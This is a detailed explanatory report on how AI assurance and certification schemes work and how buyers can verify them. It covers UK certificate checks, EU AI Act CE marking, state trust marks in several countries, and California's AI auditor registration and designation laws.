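The government started with professionalisation because it judged the market too immature to benefit fully from the other two. Competent people are useful whichever test or standard later prevails, and employers already had trouble finding them. BCS, the professional body for IT, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals. The government thought a regulated profession would be premature, so it wanted a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills first. It suggested that auditors could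 later be the first to get a professional certificate.

This order makes sense for building a market, but it does little to help buyers in the meantime. A vendor can still give a qualified auditor only two days and no access to the model. The roadmap identified the access problem and called for a study of what information assessors need. It also announced an £11 million fund for new methods of assurance.

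### What the consortium has produced

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial period of one year. BCS leads it. The other organisations among its founding members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. According to BCS, it should deliver the following in its first year:

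- a framework of skills for AI assurance professionals
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering the people who follow it
- requirements for the information that assessors need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on the future of the profession.

None of these seems to have appeared yet. In September, BCS's deputy president told a conference that the consortium would help to build "some of the foundations" of an emerging profession (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). On 30 November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) described the consortium as "driving work on the profession" but named no finished document. The consortium still has about half of its first year left, so this is not yet a failure.

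Several members have a commercial interest in the result. BCS could run a professional register, BSI sells certification, and UKAS charges for accreditation. They also have the most experience of running such schemes, and the government could hardly have left them out. The code of ethics will be more convincing if it includes rules that go against their commercial interests, such as limits on certifiers also selling advice.

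In BCS's announcement, the National Physical Laboratory's chief executive argued that assurance depends on scientifically sound methods for measuring whether AI systems are safe. Registers and codes of conduct do not provide those methods. The laboratory has since opened a Centre for AI Measurement to work on them.

### How to verify a certificate

The manager can check the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a few minutes. If it carries the UKAS symbol, the UK government's *UKAS accreditation logo and symbols* requires the certifier's accreditation number to appear directly beneath it. BSI's number for management systems, for example, is 0003. A forger can copy both the symbol and the number, so she should look up the certifier on the UKAS website and open its accreditation schedule. If ISO/IEC 42001 is not listed there, the certifier may be a legitimate firm that is accredited only for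 other work.

She can then search for the vendor by company name or certificate number on CertCheck, a free UKAS database. The result shows the certifier, date of issue, locations and scope. The scope matters most, because a certificate that covers the vendor's recruitment software, or only its Dublin office, may not apply to the agent she wants to buy.

UKAS requires every certifier it accredits for management systems to keep its clients' details on CertCheck up to date. According to UKAS (2022), a user who cannot find a company there can be confident that it has no UKAS-accredited certification. The certificate could still be genuine, because BSI, for example, also has Dutch and American accreditation, and certificates issued under those might not be on CertCheck. At launch, CertCheck covered only management systems, so certificates for products or individuals may be missing too. In these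 cases the manager should contact the certifier, using details from the accreditation body's website rather than the certificate.

Checking foreign certificates is harder. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) created a worldwide database called CertSearch, but certifiers did not have to add their certificates to it. The German accreditation body, DAkkS, objected on confidentiality grounds, arguing in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that certifiers could not send client data there without written consent. A genuine German certificate may therefore be missing from the database. The IAF closed on 1 January 2026, having agreed in principle to transfer CertSearch to its successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (IAF, 2025).

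DAkkS's *Warning* describes a fake copy of the CertSearch database that was almost indistinguishable from the real site. The manager should type in the database's address herself rather than follow a link from the vendor, for the same reason she should not trust a "click to verify" seal.

### What false and unaccredited certificates look like

UKAS publishes a list of organisations that it says falsely claim its accreditation or have issued counterfeit certificates, which can look entirely professional. Many of these organisations use familiar names. One has "UKAS" in its name and claims to be the Chinese branch of UKAS, which has no office in China. Another, UK Inspec International, has a name similar to that of INSPEC International, an unrelated company with real accreditation. A third shares most of its name with a British certifier whose UKAS accreditation ended in 2021.

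Another organisation on the list, UK Certification and Assessment Ltd, claims accreditation from a body called United Akkreditering Forum, which has no connection to UKAS. Its London address belongs to a registered-office service. A buyer who checked only that the certifier had an accreditation body would have been satisfied, so buyers also need to check that the accreditation body has passed a peer evaluation.

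Many unaccredited certificates are honest. Accreditation is usually voluntary, and a new certifier may do good work before it applies. Some private AI schemes approve their own auditors instead of relying on a national accreditation body. A seller misleads buyers by implying that an unaccredited certificate is accredited, or by presenting it as equal to one that is.

For an AI agent, the unaccredited document may be more useful than the accredited one. If an independent firm without accreditation ran 2,000 conversations with the current version and published every unauthorised refund, the manager would learn more about the agent from that report than from an accredited certificate for the vendor's management system, though she would have to judge the firm's competence herself.

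## Marks created by law: CE marking and state trust marks

A legislature can create a mark and still let sellers decide whether their own products qualify. The EU's AI Act does this for most AI systems that will have to carry CE marking. Other marks with a basis in law, such as Germany's GS mark for product safety, require an outside test first.

The furniture retailer's refund agent will probably never carry CE marking under the AI Act, which requires the mark only on systems it classes as "high-risk". Answering questions about deliveries is not on the list. Recruitment is, so if the retailer also buys a tool that ranks job applicants, the tool's provider will have to affix the mark. ("Provider" is the Act's word for a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name.)

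### Who assesses a high-risk AI system

The current rules are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked. One group of high-risk systems is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. A second group is AI in products that already need an outside assessment under EU product law, for example a component that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger.

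| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment | The provider alone, under Annex VI |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body, under Annex VII |
| AI in lifts, toys and other regulated products | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product |

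Under Annex VI, the provider of the recruitment tool makes three checks. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the rules on matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. The provider does not have to show any of this to an outsider before the tool goes on sale.

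The Act does not set a minimum level of accuracy either. The provider states the tool's accuracy in the instructions, so two recruitment tools with the same CE marking could differ a good deal in how often they overlook strong candidates.

A provider can also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons. A tool that sorts CVs by date might qualify for this exception, but one that profiles applicants can't. A system may therefore lack CE marking because its provider judged that it was not high-risk.

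Annex VII is much more demanding. The notified body examines the management system and the technical documentation, and can get access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. Once it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking, it can also demand access to the trained model. It can refuse a certificate, with reasons, and the provider can appeal. This is closer to what a buyer imagines an official mark involves. It goes well beyond an ISO/IEC 42001 audit because it covers a particular system as well as the company's management.

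When a biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority replaces the notified body under Annex VII. This is one of the few cases in which an official examines the AI system itself before use.

### The declaration, and who can withdraw the mark

An EU declaration of conformity backs each CE marking, and the provider signs it "under its sole responsibility". The declaration identifies the system and the provider, states that the system conforms to the Act, and lists any standards the provider relied on. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that it complies with EU data protection law. If a notified body took part, the declaration also gives that body's name and certificate. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years.

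A buyer can ask for the declaration and should check that it names the version being offered. The declaration is still a first-party statement, even when it refers to a notified body's certificate.

Providers affix the CE marking themselves, so no one can revoke it in the way that a certifier revokes a licence. A notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate it has issued. National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, can order a provider to correct a system, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can act against a provider that affixed the mark wrongly. A provider that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies face a lower ceiling.

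These powers also cover self-assessed systems, so a false declaration can be expensive, but an authority has to discover the problem first. A rejected job applicant may not know that the tool ranked her unfairly, and the retailer sees only the candidates the tool recommended.

### How an assessor becomes a notified body

An assessor applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is based, naming the types of AI system it wants to assess. It can support its application with a certificate from the national accreditation body or with other documents. The authority checks the application against the Act and notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the assessor is accredited and two months if it is not.

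DATUREX's *Recital 126*, which reproduces part of the Act's introductory text, lists independence, competence, freedom from conflicts of interest and suitable cybersecurity among the requirements for assessors. An assessor must have permanent access to enough staff who know the relevant types of AI and data. It may not design, sell or use the systems it assesses, or advise their providers. It must carry liability insurance and remains responsible for any work it subcontracts.

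So designation includes a finding about the assessor's expertise in AI, for which UK trade mark registration has only a loose equivalent. Designation does not guarantee good work, however. A notified body had audited the French company that made faulty breast implants.

Member states have probably designated few notified bodies under the AI Act, though the exact number is unclear. A country can't designate any until it has a notifying authority. In June 2026, ten months after the deadline, only nine member states had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, and six had named neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act.

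Buyers can look up notified bodies in the Commission's public database, NANDO. They should check both a body's number and the laws it is authorised to work under, because it keeps the same number for every law.

### The timetable and the missing standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. CE marking on an AI product today therefore refers to another law, such as the one on radio equipment.

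Some systems will remain unmarked after those dates. If the recruitment tool is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, its provider generally has to comply only if it significantly changes the tool's design. In early 2028, the manager might compare a marked tool with an older, unmarked one, and both could be legal.

One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which turn the Act's broad requirements into technical ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the Act, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

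The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote the standard, announced its publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date of its recognition as a harmonised standard.

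The standards that concern the AI system more directly are at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft open for comment in May. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, in January 2027 and the logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, in May 2027.

A provider of face recognition may assess itself only if it applies harmonised standards, or substitutes adopted by the Commission, that cover the requirements for the system. EN 18286 covers the provider's management rather than the requirements for the system, so for now the provider would need a notified body. As more standards come out, more providers will be able to assess themselves, and buyers may get better-defined requirements but fewer outside checks.

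### Germany's GS mark

The GS mark, short for *geprüfte Sicherheit* ("tested safety"), is a voluntary mark created by German product safety law. It appears on goods such as power tools, lamps and ladders. A manufacturer can't award the mark to itself and must apply to a GS body, an assessor that an authority of the German states has approved for that kind of product.

The GS body tests a sample and checks that the factory can produce goods that match it. If the sample and the factory both pass, it issues a certificate for at most five years and inspects production during that time. The GS body's name or symbol appears in the mark, so a shopper can see who tested the product.

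A drill may carry both CE marking and the GS mark, but only the GS mark always means that an approved independent body has tested that type of drill. Inspecting production works because each drill should match the tested sample, whereas an AI agent that changes every week would not stay the same as the version tested.

### CertifID

The UK government has created a mark for services that check people's identity online, for example when someone rents a flat. The technology secretary owns the mark, according to *UK CertifID Trust Mark* (2026), guidelines from OfDIA, the government office for digital identities. Providers may display it only while the service has a valid certificate from an independent certifier and is on a government register. OfDIA says the mark is a registered trade mark and is also protected under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

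Certifiers must pass two official checks. According to the *Certification scheme for the UK digital identity and attributes trust framework*, published by OfDIA, a certifier needs OfDIA's approval before it can apply to UKAS for accreditation. Only certificates from accredited certifiers count towards a place on the register.

Despite the state's involvement, the guidelines forbid providers from calling their services "government certified" or "government approved". The office writes the rules, but the certifiers decide whether a service meets them, and entry on the register is not an endorsement. Providers may say that a service is "independently certified and registered" against the government's rules.

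The guidelines also prohibit a provider from putting the mark in its website's footer, because visitors might think it covers the whole company. Each mark must appear with a number that links to the service's entry on the register. This is better than an ordinary "click to verify" seal because the government controls the linked page.

CertifID is still new. OfDIA's *UK CertifID* (2026) announced the mark in March 2026, before certification against the required version of the rules was available. The detailed guidelines followed in September.

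### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The United States has been trying since 2023 to introduce a similar mark for connected household devices, such as cameras and baby monitors. The Federal Communications Commission's rule *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) established a voluntary label with a QR code linking to security information about the product.

The FCC owns the programme but delegates most of the work. Private "label administrators" decide on applications after laboratory tests, and a lead administrator recommends standards and testing procedures. Even here, a manufacturer may test its product in its own laboratory if the laboratory is accredited and the lead administrator recognises it, but a label administrator still decides on the application.

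The first lead administrator was UL Solutions, the company behind the UL mark. In 2025 the FCC's chairman ordered an investigation into UL's and other administrators' ties to China, including test sites there. UL withdrew on 19 December. In a statement quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026), it said it had delivered "many of the foundational elements" of its role. By then the FCC had conditionally approved 11 label administrators, according to FCC (2026), but the scheme they were to run was unfinished.

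In April 2026 the FCC chose ioXt Alliance, a US non-profit that certifies connected devices, as the replacement. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) warns ioXt not to imply that the government endorses anything beyond ioXt's role in running the programme.

The Cyber Trust Mark has not yet reached shoppers. In *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports on Olivia Trusty, the official now in charge. The law firm Wiley says in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that the security controls, test methods and public registry are still unsettled. It adds that the FCC gives participants no "safe harbor", so a manufacturer could still be sued over a product that carries the mark.

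The FCC is taking comments until 23 December on how long a certification should last. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) describes a proposal for renewal every three years, with possibly more frequent checks for baby monitors and security cameras.

### State labels for AI in Asia

China has gone furthest towards an official grade for AI products. In May 2026 three government departments published GB/Z 177-2026, which grades AI devices from L1 to L4, though L4 has no criteria yet. SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026) explains that the first version covers seven product types, including phones, computers, glasses and earphones, and is guidance rather than a condition for sale.

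An L1 device carries out simple commands, while an L3 device can ask what the user means, divide a task into steps and use several tools to complete it. The tests cover 14 abilities, such as planning and memory (Zhang, 2026, *AI Agent手机下半场，国标L3只是起点*). To reach L3, a device must succeed in at least 80% of typical tasks, according to the summary in Huxiu's *AI Agent 手机下半场，“国标”L3只是起点* (2026).

Caixin's *China Issues First Level 3 Certifications Under AI Device Grading System* (2026) reports that 66 devices from 17 companies received the first L3 grades in July. Leitech, a Chinese technology publication, counted 41 computers among them, including 37 from Lenovo. Sina's *共66款！我国首批L3级AI终端测试结果公布* (2026) reports that three institutions tested the devices, and iFeng's *人工智能终端智能化分级首批测试结果公布* (2026) reports that an industry association's working group announced the results. The state wrote the standard,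 but its role in individual grading decisions is less clear.

The manufacturers chose which devices to submit, and each grade applies to one model with particular hardware and software. Zhang notes that Xiaomi still advertised its result as "national-level" and that several companies published similar L3 posters within days.

These grades are based on real product tests, which self-assessed CE marking does not offer, but they measure a device's capability, not its safety. A higher grade may call for more caution because the device does more on its own. Leitech reports that an early proposal included an L5 grade, at which AI could pay for purchases without asking the user. The final standard left it out because of the security and financial risks.

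Singapore's main scheme recognises testers instead of products. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, runs the *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. It checks whether a firm can carry out the tests it claims to offer, and looks at its track record, finances and staffing. Five firms, including PwC Singapore and Resaro, were the first to gain accreditation (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*).

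AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that each accreditation lasts a year and covers specific kinds of testing. The foundation charges no fee, so it does not depend on the firms' money, but it also wants to build up the industry and may introduce the firms to customers. The foundation warns that the firms' assessments do not cover later changes to a system or risks from connecting it to other companies' software. For the furniture retailer, that could exclude the link between the agent and the shop's payment system, where an unauthorised refund would happen.

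The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a South Korean standards organisation, awards a mark called CAT for trustworthy AI. Digital Today reports that TTA gave it to the Gyeonggi provincial government for how it governs its use of AI, which is again a judgement about an organisation. South Korea's AI law also has an article on support for certifying AI safety and trustworthiness, according to KLRI, a legal research institute.

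Japan and India have related schemes, but neither is a state safety label for AI. Japan's JC-STAR label covers the cybersecurity of connected devices, and its two lower levels are based on the manufacturer's own declaration. In 2023, India's telecoms standards body published a voluntary method for rating the fairness of AI systems, and developers can apply it themselves.

### Which marks involve an independent finding

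| Mark or scheme | Official finding about the assessor | Independent finding about the product before it gets the mark |
|---|---|---|
| CE marking, self-assessed | None, as there is no outside assessor | None |
| CE marking with a notified body under Annex VII | Yes, by a member state | Yes, on the AI system and the provider's management |
| GS mark | Yes, by an authority of the German states | Yes, on a sample and its production |
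| CertifID | Yes, by OfDIA and UKAS | Yes, on one identity service |
| Cyber Trust Mark (planned) | Yes, by the FCC for label administrators | Yes, though the maker's own laboratory may supply the tests |
| China's L3 grade | Unclear | Yes, on capability |
| Singapore's tester accreditation | Yes, by AI Verify Foundation | None, as it is not a product mark |

Only self-assessed CE marking involves neither kind of finding. A European company buying AI for recruitment or credit scoring is more likely to see this mark than any other.

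## Registered or designated: how US laws recognise AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws about firms that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Under SB 813, the state will designate some assessors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) based on their demonstrated expertise in judging AI risks. A firm with either status could truthfully call itself "recognised by the State of California", but only an IVO would have convinced an official of its expertise.

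Neither scheme has started as of December 2026, so no auditor can truthfully claim either status yet. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The register need not open until 2029.

### What an auditor files to get on the register

California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2029 to open the register of AI auditors, according to the bill's final text in *AB 1405* (2026), a record on the news site CalMatters. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

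A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. If a California law required safeguards against discrimination in the furniture retailer's recruitment tool, an audit of those safeguards would count. A test of 2,000 conversations just to see how often the refund agent can be tricked would probably not count, so the firm that ran it could award its "Certified Safe AI" shield without registering.

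To register, an auditor gives its name, its contact details and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It lists any relevant certifications or accreditations and the Californian laws under which it carries out audits. It also files an operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate or reliable, although it may black out trade secrets. The agency then issues a number and publishes the filing.

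The agency does not have to decide whether an auditor's methods work. The law sets no entrance test and does not list incompetence as a reason to reject an applicant. A firm with no accreditations can leave that part of the application blank. Even a firm whose audits consist of asking clients whether anything has gone wrong could get a registration number. It would probably break the law once it sold an audit, though, because registered auditors must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist.

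The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier draft that required the operating procedure to be detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether the audits followed best practice. The final law has no such requirement, so a buyer who opens a filing may find only a list of standards and some redacted paragraphs.

Registration imposes duties on auditors. An auditor may charge a reasonable fee, but may not have any other relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not audit a system that it designed or operated for the client. It may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with major responsibility for the audited system. The auditor's staff may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. The 2025 draft would also have barred them from taking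 one for a year afterwards.

The auditor must give the client a report that covers the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them. The report must also explain what the auditor did not assess and where it lacked access, which is probably the most useful part for a buyer. The law does not require anyone to publish the report, so the retailer's manager would have to ask the vendor for a copy.

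The law requires an auditor to make sure that its team has the knowledge and skills for the job, but the auditor makes that judgement itself. If someone reports a violation, the agency can investigate, and if it finds one, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to put things right. The agency may also adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, so the requirements for registration could become stricter without a new law.

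Unlike other auditors, licensed accountants can meet the rules on independence and reporting by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The board knows a lot about conflicts of interest, but a licence to audit company accounts is weak evidence that someone can test a language model.

### How a registration number can mislead

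A registered auditor must show its registration number "clearly and conspicuously" in all advertising for covered audits. The number helps buyers look up the auditor, but "California AI Auditor Registration No. 0417" looks like a licence to someone who has not read the law. Building contractors in California also show a state licence number in their advertisements, and most must pass an exam to get one.

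The legislature anticipated this problem and required the agency to publish a prominent statement that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement of the auditor by the state. However, the statement goes on the agency's website, and the law does not require it to appear alongside the auditor's registration number in advertisements. When the FTC dealt with misleading seals, it did not let sellers put the necessary disclosure behind a link.

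An AI vendor could add to the confusion by writing "independently audited by a California-registered AI auditor" beside its agent. The claim might be true, yet a customer could conclude that the state had approved the auditor, or even the agent. The rule about displaying the registration number applies to advertising for audits, so the vendor could leave out the number the customer would need to check the claim.

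If the manager has the number, she can find out which standards the auditor applies and whether it has any accreditation, which would be better evidence of its competence than the registration. She may not find any complaints, because the law does not require the agency to publish misconduct reports, only to keep them and share them with other state agencies where enforcement requires it.

The fee could itself become a barrier. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, an analysis for a state senate committee (Burnley, 2025), reports the agency's estimate that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors split that whole estimated cost equally, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which would keep out small firms regardless of their skill. The agency may charge much less, since the law sets only a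 maximum.

### What designation adds

SB 813 defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated "as having demonstrated expertise" in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying the metrics and methods for assessing them. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit qualifications showing their competence, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents the agency can use to verify the application.

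The agency must write the criteria for designation. At a minimum, it has to consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from a company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

Under both SB 813 and the UK's competence test for owners of certification marks, an official decides whether the applicant can do the job. SB 813 is more specific because it covers expertise in AI risk. Its process is even more similar to the way EU countries designate notified bodies.

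| | Registration under AB 1405 | Designation under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency decides | That the auditor has registered | That the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk |
| Who needs it | Anyone who sells covered AI audits from 2029 | Nobody |
| Later checks | Investigation of reported violations | An annual report from the IVO, and procedures for suspension |
| What the state says it does not endorse | The auditor | Any AI system or model |

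As the last row shows, California disclaims any endorsement of registered auditors, because it has not judged them. SB 813 has no similar disclaimer about IVOs, since designation is a favourable judgement about them.

The value of the agency's judgement will depend on criteria that do not exist yet. The agency could decide entirely on paperwork, because the law does not require it to watch an applicant test a model, as UKAS does with certifiers, or to check whether the applicant can find known faults in a system. The final law sets no expiry date for designations, although earlier drafts ended each one after three years.

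The agency must have its application requirements, criteria and suspension procedures ready by 1 January 2028, but the law sets no date for the first designation. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press report on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, wrongly describes this as a deadline for certifying IVOs.

An IVO's annual report must summarise its standards and methods and describe any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. It does not have to include results. The January 2026 draft would have required total results from the IVO's assessments and a list of the corrections it had ordered. Without this information, the agency will find it harder to notice an IVO that never finds anything wrong, which is one sign that it approves systems without properly checking them.

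### No state endorsement and no seal

The final law keeps the June 2026 draft's public statement that the state does not recommend or endorse any AI system. The agency must publish the statement prominently on its website, and a separate section repeats that nothing in the law amounts to an endorsement.

SB 813 does not create a seal either, and its final text sets no standard that an AI product could pass. Under the June draft, a state commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" for each kind of system, and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum. IVOs would have specialised in the higher standard, so a developer could have told buyers that its product exceeded the law's requirements. Under the final law, two IVOs could assess the same refund agent by different methods and reach conclusions that are hard to compare.

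An IVO can still design its own badge and register it as a trade mark. A shield with the words "Assessed by a California-designated IVO" could be truthful, but it would not show whether the agent did well. The UK's guidelines for its CertifID mark forbid phrases like "government approved", but SB 813 has no rules on how IVOs or their clients may advertise a designation. The agency might include such rules in its criteria.

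### From legal immunity to relevant evidence

By late March 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the state's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" to certify AI models and applications. Developers' main incentive to seek certification was protection from lawsuits.

| Version | Who would designate the assessors | Effect in a lawsuit over injury or damage |
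|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certification is a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | The court presumes that the developer of a certified product took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special effect |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | No special effect |
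| Final law | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

Suppose the retailer's certified agent tells a customer to leave out a bolt when assembling a bunk bed, and the bed collapses and injures a child. Under the March 2025 version, even a careless developer could have defeated the family's claim by producing the certificate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warns that the defence would also have protected companies that used a certified product, such as the retailer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars, sends them out anyway, and cannot be sued when one kills a pedestrian.

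The committee's concerns led to the May version. Its presumption protected only the developer, and the family could overcome it with evidence of carelessness. The family has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case anyway, so the presumption gave developers much less protection than the original defence, though it might have helped them in settlement talks.

The presumption was gone by January 2026. In July a committee of the state assembly proposed the wording on evidence that is now law, which lets a court consider how thorough the audit was and give the audit the weight it deserves. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 bill, had argued that courts could already do this. They said a company that met meaningful standards could say so in its defence, and harmed consumers should not lose their rights because a certifier had set poor standards.

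### What each version would have rewarded

Under the first version, a lenient certifier's certificate would have given the same legal protection as a strict one's, so developers would have had good reason to choose the lenient certifier. The committee expected competing certifiers to keep lowering their standards to win clients. The people most likely to suffer from a bad certificate, like the child in the bunk bed, would have had no say in choosing the certifier.

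The Attorney General could revoke a certifier's designation if one of its certified products caused significant harm. This was a restraint on certifiers, which would have had little to sell without a designation. But the committee found few ways for the Attorney General to detect problems early. Certifiers were to audit their own independence and report the findings. A lenient certifier might have collected fees for years before one of its certified products caused significant harm.

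The presumption would have reduced this problem but not removed it. A family's lawyer could have tried to show that the certifier's tests were weak, so a certificate based on weak tests would have helped the developer somewhat less in court than one based on rigorous tests. The developer would still have started with the presumption in its favour whichever certifier it used.

The final law gives IVOs almost no legal advantage to offer customers. Its rule on evidence covers any audit that follows a standard identified under the law, so it may not matter whether an IVO carried it out. IVOs will have to persuade buyers that their assessments are worth having. The committee had suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government purchasers could be enough of a reward for certification.

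This is a better incentive if buyers can tell a strict IVO from a lenient one, but they will struggle to do so without published results. Demand may also be low. A vendor with a weak product can decline to hire an IVO, and an IVO with only three or four large clients would depend heavily on keeping each of them.

Serious assessments are expensive too. The press report from McNerney's site describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided this access for free, which shows that even an honest assessor can depend on the company it is investigating.

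Anthropic, another AI developer, has proposed funding evaluators through the government or a shared pool of money, so that they don't depend on any one developer. SB 813 does not provide either kind of funding.

Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, also had a reason to want certificates to carry legal protection, because it hoped to issue them. It told the committee in 2025 that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them. This does not show that the plan was bad, since people who know a field well often propose rules for it.

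### Could the state judge expertise in such a young field?

The California Chamber of Commerce criticised the June 2026 draft for relying on a commission of seven people. It argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards and auditing methods for medicine, finance, transport and the many other fields that use AI. It contrasted the commission with established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) suggested more staff or specialist working groups in response.

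Supporters replied that a standing commission was better than writing technical requirements into statute. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that requirements in a statute could be obsolete before they took effect, whereas a commission could keep updating them with help from independent experts.

The legislature then dropped the commission. The agency no longer writes standards for AI products, which makes its task much smaller, and it must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These changes meet most of the Chamber's objection to the commission. However, the working groups advise on the criteria for assessors, and the law does not give them a role in individual decisions, so agency staff may have to decide alone whether an applicant's tests for biological or cyber risks are any good. Companies that expect to be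 assessed will also have helped write the criteria, although the presence of rivals and safety experts should limit their influence.

Industry groups also argued that AI auditing hardly existed as a profession to regulate. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance described it as a new field that lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' conduct and enough resources. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called it "virtually non-existent".

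TechEquity Action, a group that supported AB 1405, argued instead that a young field needs structure to grow. It also said independent audits might have caught automated systems with error rates above 90% before they affected people's unemployment benefits and health insurance. Oakland Privacy, another supporter, expected new audit requirements to attract new auditors and thought a register would help companies find them.

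The field's immaturity is a good argument against making companies buy audits that nobody yet knows how to do well, but a much weaker one against a register, which can operate while standards develop. It also makes designation difficult in practice, because an official needs a benchmark for "demonstrated expertise" and experts do not yet agree on one. In their own letter, the trade groups said that auditors should have "appropriate certification confirming their credentials". AB 1405 does not provide such certification, though SB 813 might.

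TechNet also worried that each state would define good practice differently, so a developer could face conflicting assessments. The final version of SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and no company has to use an IVO, so the burden in California should be light for now.

That could change. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. She added that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations, which California has yet to supply.

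### Who judges the auditor elsewhere

| Law or proposal | Does anyone have to hire an auditor? | Who judges the auditor's competence? |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Not under this law | The auditor itself, unless the agency investigates |
| California, SB 813 | No | The Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year | In practice, the developer that hires the auditor |
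| Virginia's feasibility study | No | Nobody yet |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Federal draft, Great American AI Act | Yes, large frontier developers, twice a year | A federal centre, which would license auditors |

Unlike SB 813, Illinois's SB 315 makes audits compulsory and does not have the state choose the auditors. The legislature passed it in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker has since signalled that he would sign it. It applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and pay a third party every year to check that it complies with the law.

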